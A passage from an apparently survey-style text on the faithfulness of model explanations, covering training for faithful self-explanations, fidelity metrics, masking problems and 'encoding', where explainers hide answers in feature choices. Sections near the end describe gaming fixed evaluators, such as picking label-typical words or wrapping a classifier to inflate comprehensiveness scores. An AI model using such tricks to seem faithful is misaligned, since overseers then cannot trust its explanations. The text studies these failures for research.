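In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would answer without the cue.

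### Explanations built from the most influential word

In all these experiments, someone or something has to propose the cue. An attribution method can find one by testing every word. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used this approach in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* with the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu-2, an open model. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news headlines.

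For each word $w$ in a text $x$, they measured how much the probability of the model's predicted class $\hat y$ fell when the marker REDACTED replaced the word:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

This is a deletion effect, like those in the earlier "not good" example. The classifier gives that phrase a 0.9 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.1 and removing "good" lowers it to 0.6, so "not" is the more influential word.

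Doi and colleagues turned the most influential word into three kinds of explanation. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, they are:

- **Attribution:** the word itself, "hate".
- **Redaction:** the text with the word hidden, "I REDACTED waking up early".
- **Counterfactual:** the text with a replacement that should change the prediction, "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 suggests the replacement.

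Each training example contains the text, the model's own prediction, a request for one kind of explanation, and the explanation. Only the explanation's tokens count towards the cross-entropy loss, so the model isn't trained to repeat its prediction. Each training run used 50,000 explanations, plus 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original instruction training to help prevent the model from forgetting other skills. For the 7B model, building the labels took about 21 hours on a GPU, and a training run took about 8.

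The test applies each explanation to the text and checks whether the model's prediction changes. For an attribution, this means hiding the word that the model named. The table shows how often the prediction changed, before and after training, leaving out explanations that broke the format or the one-word limit:

| Model and explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
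| 7B, redaction | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The score rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct classes instead of explanations mostly made little difference or lowered the score, so the improvement doesn't come from simply learning the task better.

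The trained model's score of 30% is close to what the labels themselves achieve. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, hiding the most influential word changed the 7B model's prediction only 34.2% of the time. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability of the predicted class falls below one half. Hiding the most influential word lowers that probability the most, so if that doesn't change the prediction, hiding any other single word won't either. This makes 34.2% roughly the highest score one-word attributions can get. The comparison is approximate because the two scores come from different tweets and training may have changed how the model responds to missing words.

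A model's counterfactuals can change the prediction more often than its training labels do, because the choice of replacement word also matters. On tweets, the 13B model's counterfactuals changed the prediction 59.5% of the time, compared with only 43.5% for its training labels. The format and length requirements may also have removed some of the harder cases.

### Ranking explanations by their attributions

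One-word explanations are easy to build from attribution scores, but users usually want a few sentences. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had the model generate the explanations, then used attribution scores to choose between them.

Researchers compute two sets of scores for the words in the prompt. One measures how much each word contributed to the probability of the model's answer, and the other measures how much it contributed to the probability of the explanation. If the same words matter most for both the answer and the explanation, the two sets of scores have a high rank correlation.

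In one example, the model answers that sailors want "windy" weather. The words "sails" and "windy" contribute strongly to that answer. The best of five explanations draws on the same words and has a correlation of 0.25. The worst puts more weight on "calm seas" and has a correlation of 0.08.

The researchers applied this to more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, and called the collection the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. Their main attribution method was LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. Each question takes about 3,000 runs, because LIME uses 500 altered prompts for the answer and another 500 for each of five explanations.

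The best and worst explanations for each question form a pair for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons between two texts. For a better explanation $e^+$ and a worse one $e^-$, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

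Here $x$ is the question with the model's answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the better explanation gains probability relative to the worse one.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, DPO raised the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B only slightly, from 0.182 to 0.206. Generating five explanations with the untrained model and keeping the best one gives 0.313, so training closed less than a fifth of the gap. Some of that gap may come from noise in the LIME scores, which training could not reproduce. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved from 0.225 to 0.247. Admoni and colleagues report that the trend holds for Qwen2.5-7B, but the correlation of the worst explanations barely rose, from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

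Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did worse than DPO and lowered the average correlation from 0.182 to 0.107. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce only the best explanation for each question. They argue that training needs to include the rejected explanations too.

This could matter because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the chosen text, including its tone, length and stock phrases. In DPO, the rejected explanation shares many of these features, so their effects largely cancel and the differences between the two texts matter more. This explains why supervised fine-tuning might achieve little, but neither this nor the experiments explain why it made the explanations so much worse than before.

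This method's scores show which prompt words made the explanation likely, whether or not the explanation mentions them. An explanation could therefore depend heavily on "sails" and still attribute the answer to something else.

### Training known preferences into the model

In the fourth approach, researchers decide in advance what should influence the model, so they don't have to measure influence for each input. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues created 100 imaginary decision-makers, each with one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. Every option has five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100.

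The decision-maker picks the option with the higher weighted sum, $\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalized value for it. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for size. One condo scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for size, and another scores 0.4 and 0.1. If the condos are equal on the other three attributes, Macbeth picks the first, because these two attributes add $72-20=52$ to its sum and $32-4=28$ to the other's. Because the weights are random, a model can't guess them from what most people want in a home.

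Plunkett and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 examples that stated the weights for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results.

To find out which weights the models really used, the researchers asked for 50 new choices per decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression:

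$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ over } b)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i(a_i-b_i)\Bigr)$$

The fitted $\beta_i$ are the learned weights. The table shows how they correlate with the weights that the models reported:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could already report their weights moderately well before anyone trained them to do so, whereas the untrained Qwen3-8B almost never acknowledged that a hint had influenced it.

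The second stage used the researchers' chosen weights as labels, but the models had learned these weights imperfectly. The correlation between chosen and learned weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that reported every chosen weight perfectly would therefore score only 0.84 or 0.87 in the table, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are closer to the limit than they seem.

Plunkett and colleagues deliberately trained the models to report the chosen weights rather than the learned ones. The learned weights probably differ from the chosen ones because of common-sense preferences, such as a preference for larger condos. Training on the learned weights could have taught the models to report these preferences, which would have raised their scores without improving their self-knowledge. Even so, the researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Training on choices may have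 taught the models to state the weights as well as to use them.

### How this compares with training an attribution network

The four approaches rely on attribution to very different degrees:

| Source of the training signal | Runs per training case | Relation to feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning without a cue | 2, or more if answers are sampled | One deletion effect |
| Most influential word | One per word, plus one | Every deletion effect, but only the largest is kept |
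| Ranked explanations | About 3,000 with LIME | Full sets of scores, used to compare explanations |
| Known preferences | None to measure influence | Weights known in advance |

The one-word explanations and the hint labels are closest to CXPlain. The reinforcement learning of Cheah and colleagues is more like FastSHAP, in that both methods train the explainer without correct explanations to copy and score its output against experiments on the target model.

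Label noise has a different effect on language models than on attribution networks. Suppose that, for a group of prompts the explainer can't tell apart, a fraction $q$ of the labels are "change". If the explainer gives "change" a probability of $p$, its expected cross-entropy is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. A network trained with squared error outputs the average label, but a language model that gives its most likely answer outputs the most common one. Random errors therefore do little harm as long as the correct label remains the most common. The drawback is that "the answer would change" sounds the same whether $q$ is 0.51 or 0.99, unless someone looks at the probabilities.

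Systematic errors, such as missing the influence of a duplicated hint, carry over just as they do in attribution networks.

Most of these training signals also don't penalize a model for leaving out an influence. Shapley values, by contrast, have a fixed total, so a network that ignores an important word must assign its effect to other words. A model that correctly reports the effect of a hint isn't penalized for ignoring everything else in the prompt, and a one-word explanation can't name a second cause. Plunkett and colleagues do score a complete list of influences, but their prompt already names all five attributes.

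## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

The network that Yang and colleagues trained on restaurant reviews has a rank correlation of 0.61 with its reference. After training, Qwen3-8B gets 83.4% of its hint explanations completely right. Both numbers measure how well an explainer matches its labels. They don't measure whether the labels describe the target model correctly, or whether someone who reads the explanation can predict what the model will do next. An explainer can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a network that perfectly predicts the effect of each single deletion will give a duplicated hint a score near zero, even if the model relies on the hint, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

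### Does the explainer match its reference?

Squared error averages the squared gaps between two lists of scores. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. If feature $i$ differs by $d_i$ places between the two rankings of $m$ features, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Top-k overlap counts how many of the $k$ highest-scoring features appear in both lists.

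These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the reference scores for four words are 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Explainer A outputs 0.40, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. Explainer B outputs 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04.

| | Squared error | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 1 of 2 | 0.99 |
| Explainer B | 0.041 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

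Explainer A identifies the one word that matters, and its rank correlation is low only because it misorders words that have almost no effect. Explainer B ranks the words correctly but estimates every effect at twice its true size. Despite its low rank correlation, A is the better choice for someone who needs to know how much a word changes the output.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in their seed test of KernelSHAP. The full results, from 500 reviews and five seeds, also cover top-5 overlap and squared error:

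| Method | Rank correlation | Shared words in top 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 |

Low squared error doesn't imply stable rankings. With 25 samples, the squared error is the lowest in the table, yet the order of the words is almost random. The likely reason is that most words in a review have scores near zero, so two runs can give each word similar scores and still rank the words differently. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review share about one of their five most important words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts.

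A different weakness of top-k overlap is that some of it occurs by chance. Two random lists of $k$ words from a text of $n$ words share $k^2/n$ words on average. On the MNLI sentence pairs, two KernelSHAP runs with 25 samples shared 3.41 of their top ten words, but two random top-ten lists from a 30-word text would share 3.3 on average. The rank correlation between the runs was only 0.06.

Squared error can also make an explainer look better than the method that produced its labels. On MNLI, the network's squared error against the reference was 0.0096, while a second run of the reference method had an error of 0.019. But the second run ranked the words much better, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with the network's 0.42. Its squared error is higher because both runs contain sampling noise, whereas the network adds little. For reviews, Yang and colleagues give errors of 0.0000045 for the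 network and 0.0066 for a second run. If the network can't predict the noise in the reference, its error should be at least half the second run's, so the two figures are probably on different scales.

Admoni and colleagues compared the attributions of an answer with those of its explanation and found rank correlation more informative than cosine similarity. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the worst and best of five explanations had average rank correlations of 0.05 and 0.32, but their cosine similarities were 0.077 and 0.087, which are hard to tell apart. A few large scores can dominate cosine similarity, as they do for Explainer A.

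A wider spread is only useful if it reflects real differences, though, because noisy scores would also separate five equally good explanations. Admoni and colleagues ranked the same explanations with a second attribution method, integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, although the paper describes them as moderate agreement. Training on one method's scores also did little to improve the scores from the other, so matching a reference method is only useful to the extent that the method itself is accurate.

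### Does the reference match the target model?

The true influences on a model's output are unknown, so an explanation can't be checked against them directly. The usual substitute is to remove features and see whether the output changes as the attribution scores predict. A deletion curve shows the model's output or accuracy as features are removed, most important first. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. The area under each curve summarizes the result in one number. On ImageNette, FastSHAP's areas were 0.51 for deletion and 0.79 for insertion.

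Yang and colleagues masked the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of words in each method's ranking and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with their network's ranking than with KernelSHAP's at 200 samples, but more slowly than with KernelSHAP's at 2,000. On reviews, the network was closer to the reference overall than KernelSHAP at 2,000 samples, but KernelSHAP was better at finding the words that the classifier needed.

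Two related metrics test a chosen set of words $E$ instead of a whole ranking. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus E),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(E)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the chosen words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so lower is better. For example, the classifier gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, "not" alone 0.6, and "good" alone 0.1. Choosing "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Choosing "good" swaps the two values, so "not" is the better explanation on both metrics.

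Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores diverge when words are redundant. If a review contains both "great" and "excellent", either word may be enough to keep the model confident. An explanation that names only "great" then scores very well on sufficiency and very poorly on comprehensiveness.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

All these tests run the model on texts or images with parts missing, which may not have appeared in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested an image classifier that was 76.7% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original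 classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model's response to an unfamiliar input may reflect something else.

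Suppose a researcher trains a BERT model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask marker. Every masked input is then identical, and no such input occurred in training. The model's output for the marker therefore depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, and so does every importance score computed from that output.

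Hase and colleagues also removed the same random words in several ways and compared the effect on accuracy. On film reviews, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing the words with the mask marker did. Because the words were the same, the difference came from the method of removal.

Hase and colleagues address this by also training the model on a copy of each example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it also lowered the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find from 55.8 points to 31.6. They suggest that standard training makes it easier to find masks that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

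This remedy works only for someone who can train the target model, and the resulting explanations describe the newly trained model. Hooker and colleagues' method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), instead leaves the target model unchanged. It deletes the supposedly important pixels from every training and test image, trains a separate classifier from scratch and measures how much accuracy drops.

A small experiment shows why retraining helps. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless features as most important. Deleting those features without retraining the model quickly lowered accuracy, so this worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

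But ROAR has its own flaws:

- It tests a different model from the one that needs explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.
- If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.
- It measures how much features matter for accuracy across a dataset. As *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, that differs from their importance to any specific prediction.
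- The results partly reflect the structure of the data, so *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking attribution methods by ROAR scores alone.

The most troublesome flaw is that the retrained model can learn from the shape or position of the deleted area. Suppose an attribution method marks the top left corner of every cat photograph and the bottom right corner of every dog photograph. After deletion, the retrained model can tell cats from dogs by the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the method appears to have missed the important pixels. In a test that keeps the marked pixels and deletes the rest, the same leak makes the method look better than it is.

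*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leak strongly affects the results of pixel tests. Its alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the hole with noisy interpolated values, which makes its shape harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this kind of filling relies on the properties of images, so it doesn't carry over to text.

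*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) trains a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs and uses it for every attribution method. Random masks don't depend on the class, so the model can't learn how a particular method's masks encode it. Hase and colleagues objected to EVAL-X, an earlier evaluator of this kind, because a separate evaluation model may not show whether explanations fit the target model, and the same objection applies here.

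Unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem in the hint experiments on language models, because a multiple-choice question without a hint is an ordinary prompt and the model's answer to it is easy to interpret. The risk to labels is greater when researchers replace words with a marker, as Doi and colleagues did with REDACTED and Admoni and colleagues did with padding symbols in their LIME runs.

### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

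An explanation in words can describe a general rule, which deleting a few words from the input doesn't test. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore measure counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a reader can use the explanation to infer the model's answers to related questions. Their main metric, precision, is the share of these inferences that match the model's real answers. A second metric, generality, measures the variety of questions the explanation lets a reader answer.

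In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually reasonable but misleading about how the model answers related questions.

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision did not correlate with plausibility (how correct and coherent people found the explanation), so human approval is a poor measure of fidelity. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) draws the same distinction and reports that explanations written to convince often fail counterfactual tests.

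Precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the reader would have done anyway. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and gives the explanation "All birds can fly". A reader then predicts its answers about five other birds:

| Can it fly? | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
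| Hawk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kiwi | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ostrich | No | No | Yes |

The explanation has a precision of 4 in 5, or 80%. But the reader got 3 in 5 right without it, so the gain is only 20 percentage points. If all the questions had been about birds like sparrows and hawks, precision would have been 100% and the gain zero.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

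$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. In the example it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the explanation halved the reader's errors. A negative value means the explanation made the reader's predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested the ordinary explanations of 18 models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's description. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as readers. The explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. An NSG of 100% is impossible if the target answers inconsistently, but that explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% measured.

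Averages also hide harmful cases. For about 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

The choice of follow-up questions affects all these scores. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. If the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues limit this problem by using follow-up cases from real data, each differing from the original case in at most two features.

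How much an explanation helps depends just as much on who reads it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well language models and people could predict a model's behavior on general knowledge questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model but only 15 for a stronger one, which predicted better to begin with. For 28 human participants, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language model used as a judge agreed with the people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with such judges may not apply to human readers.

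Simulatability also allows a direct comparison between attributions and explanations in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned attribution scores into sentences and gave them to GPT-5-mini, which predicted another model's answer to a second question about the same passage. For Llama-3-8B, the share of exactly correct predictions changed as follows:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
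|---|---|
| Most important word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 |
| Model's reasoning before its answer | +24.0 |

Rewriting the attributions fluently didn't make them more useful, but a whole sentence helped far more than a single word. But part of the gain comes from help with the task itself. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of other models, the gain still averaged 18.2 points. A high simulatability gain therefore shows that an explanation helps with prediction, but not that it describes what drove the original answer.

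### Scoring yes-or-no questions about edits

In counterfactual prediction, the explainer makes the prediction itself, so no reader is needed. Li and colleagues call a completely correct explanation an exact match. To score whether the answer changes, they use macro F1. For each class, "change" and "no change",

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct predictions of that class, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases. Macro F1 is the average of the two values, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

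Suppose that 10 out of 100 edits change the model's answer. One explainer always predicts "no change". Another finds 8 of the 10 changes but raises 10 false alarms:

| | Accuracy | F1, "change" | F1, "no change" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 90% | 0 | 95 | 47 |
| Finds 8 of 10 changes | 88% | 57 | 93 | 75 |

Accuracy favours an explainer that has learned nothing about the edits. Exact match has the same weakness, because an explainer that always repeats the original answer would also score 90%.

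The untrained Qwen3-8B shows how much the base rate can matter. It named the right letter only 35.3% of the time, because it was rarely right when a hint changed the answer. If the hints had changed only a tenth of the answers, it would have scored 88% with the same success rates on changed and unchanged answers. An exact-match score therefore needs to be compared with that of the best simple rule, just as precision needs to be compared with that of a reader who hasn't seen the explanation.

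The metrics fit the three questions as follows:

| Question | Scores for features | Explanations in words |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explainer match its reference? | Squared error, rank correlation, top-k overlap | Exact match and macro F1 against the labels; rank correlation between the attributions of answer and explanation |
| Does the reference match the target model? | Deletion and insertion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, ROAR | Repeated runs of the target with and without the edit |
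| Does the explanation help someone predict the model? | Simulatability gain, after turning the scores into sentences | Simulatability gain and NSG; for a stated edit, exact match compared with a simple rule |

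## Can an explainer score well without explaining anything?

Many tests of fidelity give an explanation to a second model and check whether that model can recover the answer. An explainer can pass such a test without showing what the answer depended on if it works out the answer itself and hides it in the explanation, which is called encoding. Researchers have clearly demonstrated encoding in networks that select features, but the evidence for explanations in words is more mixed.

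### A digit hidden in the choice of a pixel

L2X and INVASE, two amortized methods from the late 2010s, each train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few features. A predictor sees only those features and guesses the label. For an input $x$ with label $y$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid x_s)-\lambda|s|\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the set of selected features, $x_s$ is the input with everything else masked, and $\lambda$ is a price per feature. INVASE charges for each feature in this way, while L2X fixes a limit in advance.

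The selector is supposed to find the features that determine the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that it can score well without doing so. They trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it select one pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image.

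The selector classified the digit and picked a pixel whose position stood for it, and the predictor learned to read the digit from that position. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but a choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favours this solution. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each extra feature, then the best selector picks at most one feature per input. The proof assigns a different selection to each class, so the predictor can identify the class from the selection alone, without using any feature values. Selecting several features for their values can't improve the prediction, and it incurs a larger penalty. A related result covers uncertain labels, where each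 pattern of selected features can represent a different set of class probabilities.

Another lemma is that if the label follows a decision tree whose branches lead to different sets of features, the best selector leaves out the features that only choose the branch. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is one of the paper's examples of such a feature. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal value means that heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and then show only the imaging or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which test is visible, so the explanation never has to include it.

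The researchers tested this on three synthetic datasets in which an eleventh feature decided which of the other ten affected the label. That feature mattered in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. With perfect training, both rates should have been zero. The researchers attribute the selections that did occur to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to a feature limit in L2X that left room for extra features.

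### Taking away the shared code

The remedy is to train the predictor without using the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the label, so the predictor has to rely on the visible values. EVAL-X uses such a predictor to score explanations from any method. REAL-X uses one during training, so that the selector scores well only if the values it shows are informative.

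The table compares each method's accuracy on MNIST using its own predictor with its accuracy using EVAL-X. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor together, so it controls for the other details of the method.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

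L2X's 11.4% is about the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit. In a separate test, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether each one showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

EVAL-X is much less sensitive to the omission of a deciding feature, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation is complete. On the first synthetic dataset, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature and L2X selected it only 24% of the time, but their EVAL-X accuracies were 68.6% and 68.4%.

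Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a small example that makes the problem precise. Two numbers are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. A selector can use this code:

| Numbers | What the selector shows | Sum | Sums that fit the visible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first is 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
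| 0 and 1 | The second is 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 and 0 | The second is 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |

A predictor given the code gets every sum right, even though 62.5% of the values are hidden and the visible ones never determine the sum on their own.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows. REAL-X doesn't meet this condition, because its selector reads the whole input before choosing. Its predictor can't learn a code, so training does little to push the selector toward one, but the choices can still carry information about hidden values. SUWR, the method Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. In the troponin case, it would have to reveal the troponin value before using it to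 choose between the scans.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) similarly defines encoding as predictive power beyond that of the values shown. It also reports encoding in explanations generated by a large language model.

### Gaming a fixed evaluator

Training the predictor on random subsets removes the private code, but an explainer can still mislead it by choosing what to leave out. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". The full summary might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%. The evaluator's estimate is sound given what it was shown, since the words "chest pain" alone do suggest a higher risk.

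Any method that rates features by their support for one chosen class, including SHAP and FastSHAP, can score well without explaining anything. Keeping only the top-rated features hides the evidence against that class. If the chosen class is the true label, those features can predict the label better than the full input does. Using the model's predicted class instead prevents this on average, but individual explanations can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

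In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) set out to game EVAL-X. They used a BERT classifier of film reviews with 92.5% accuracy. For each review, they took the classifier's prediction and picked the words most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier used any of them. EVAL-X accuracy was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. They count encoding as detected when the score falls by more than 10%, so explanations of ten or more words passed.

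An explainer with direct access to the evaluator can score well by selecting a single word. It tries the words of the review until it finds one for which the evaluator outputs the desired label.

These explanations differ from the one-pixel code because a word such as "wonderful" really is evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X correctly measures how well the words predict the label, but it does not measure whether the classifier relied on them, which is the weakness Hase and colleagues had pointed out.

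Tests that run the target model have a different weakness, because someone who controls the model can alter it to raise the scores. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a program that recognizes reviews with words missing and returns extreme probabilities for them, but leaves predictions on ordinary reviews unchanged. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for LIME's explanations of the unmodified classifier. This weakness matters most when developers report scores for their own systems.

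### Rewarding reasoning that helps a second model

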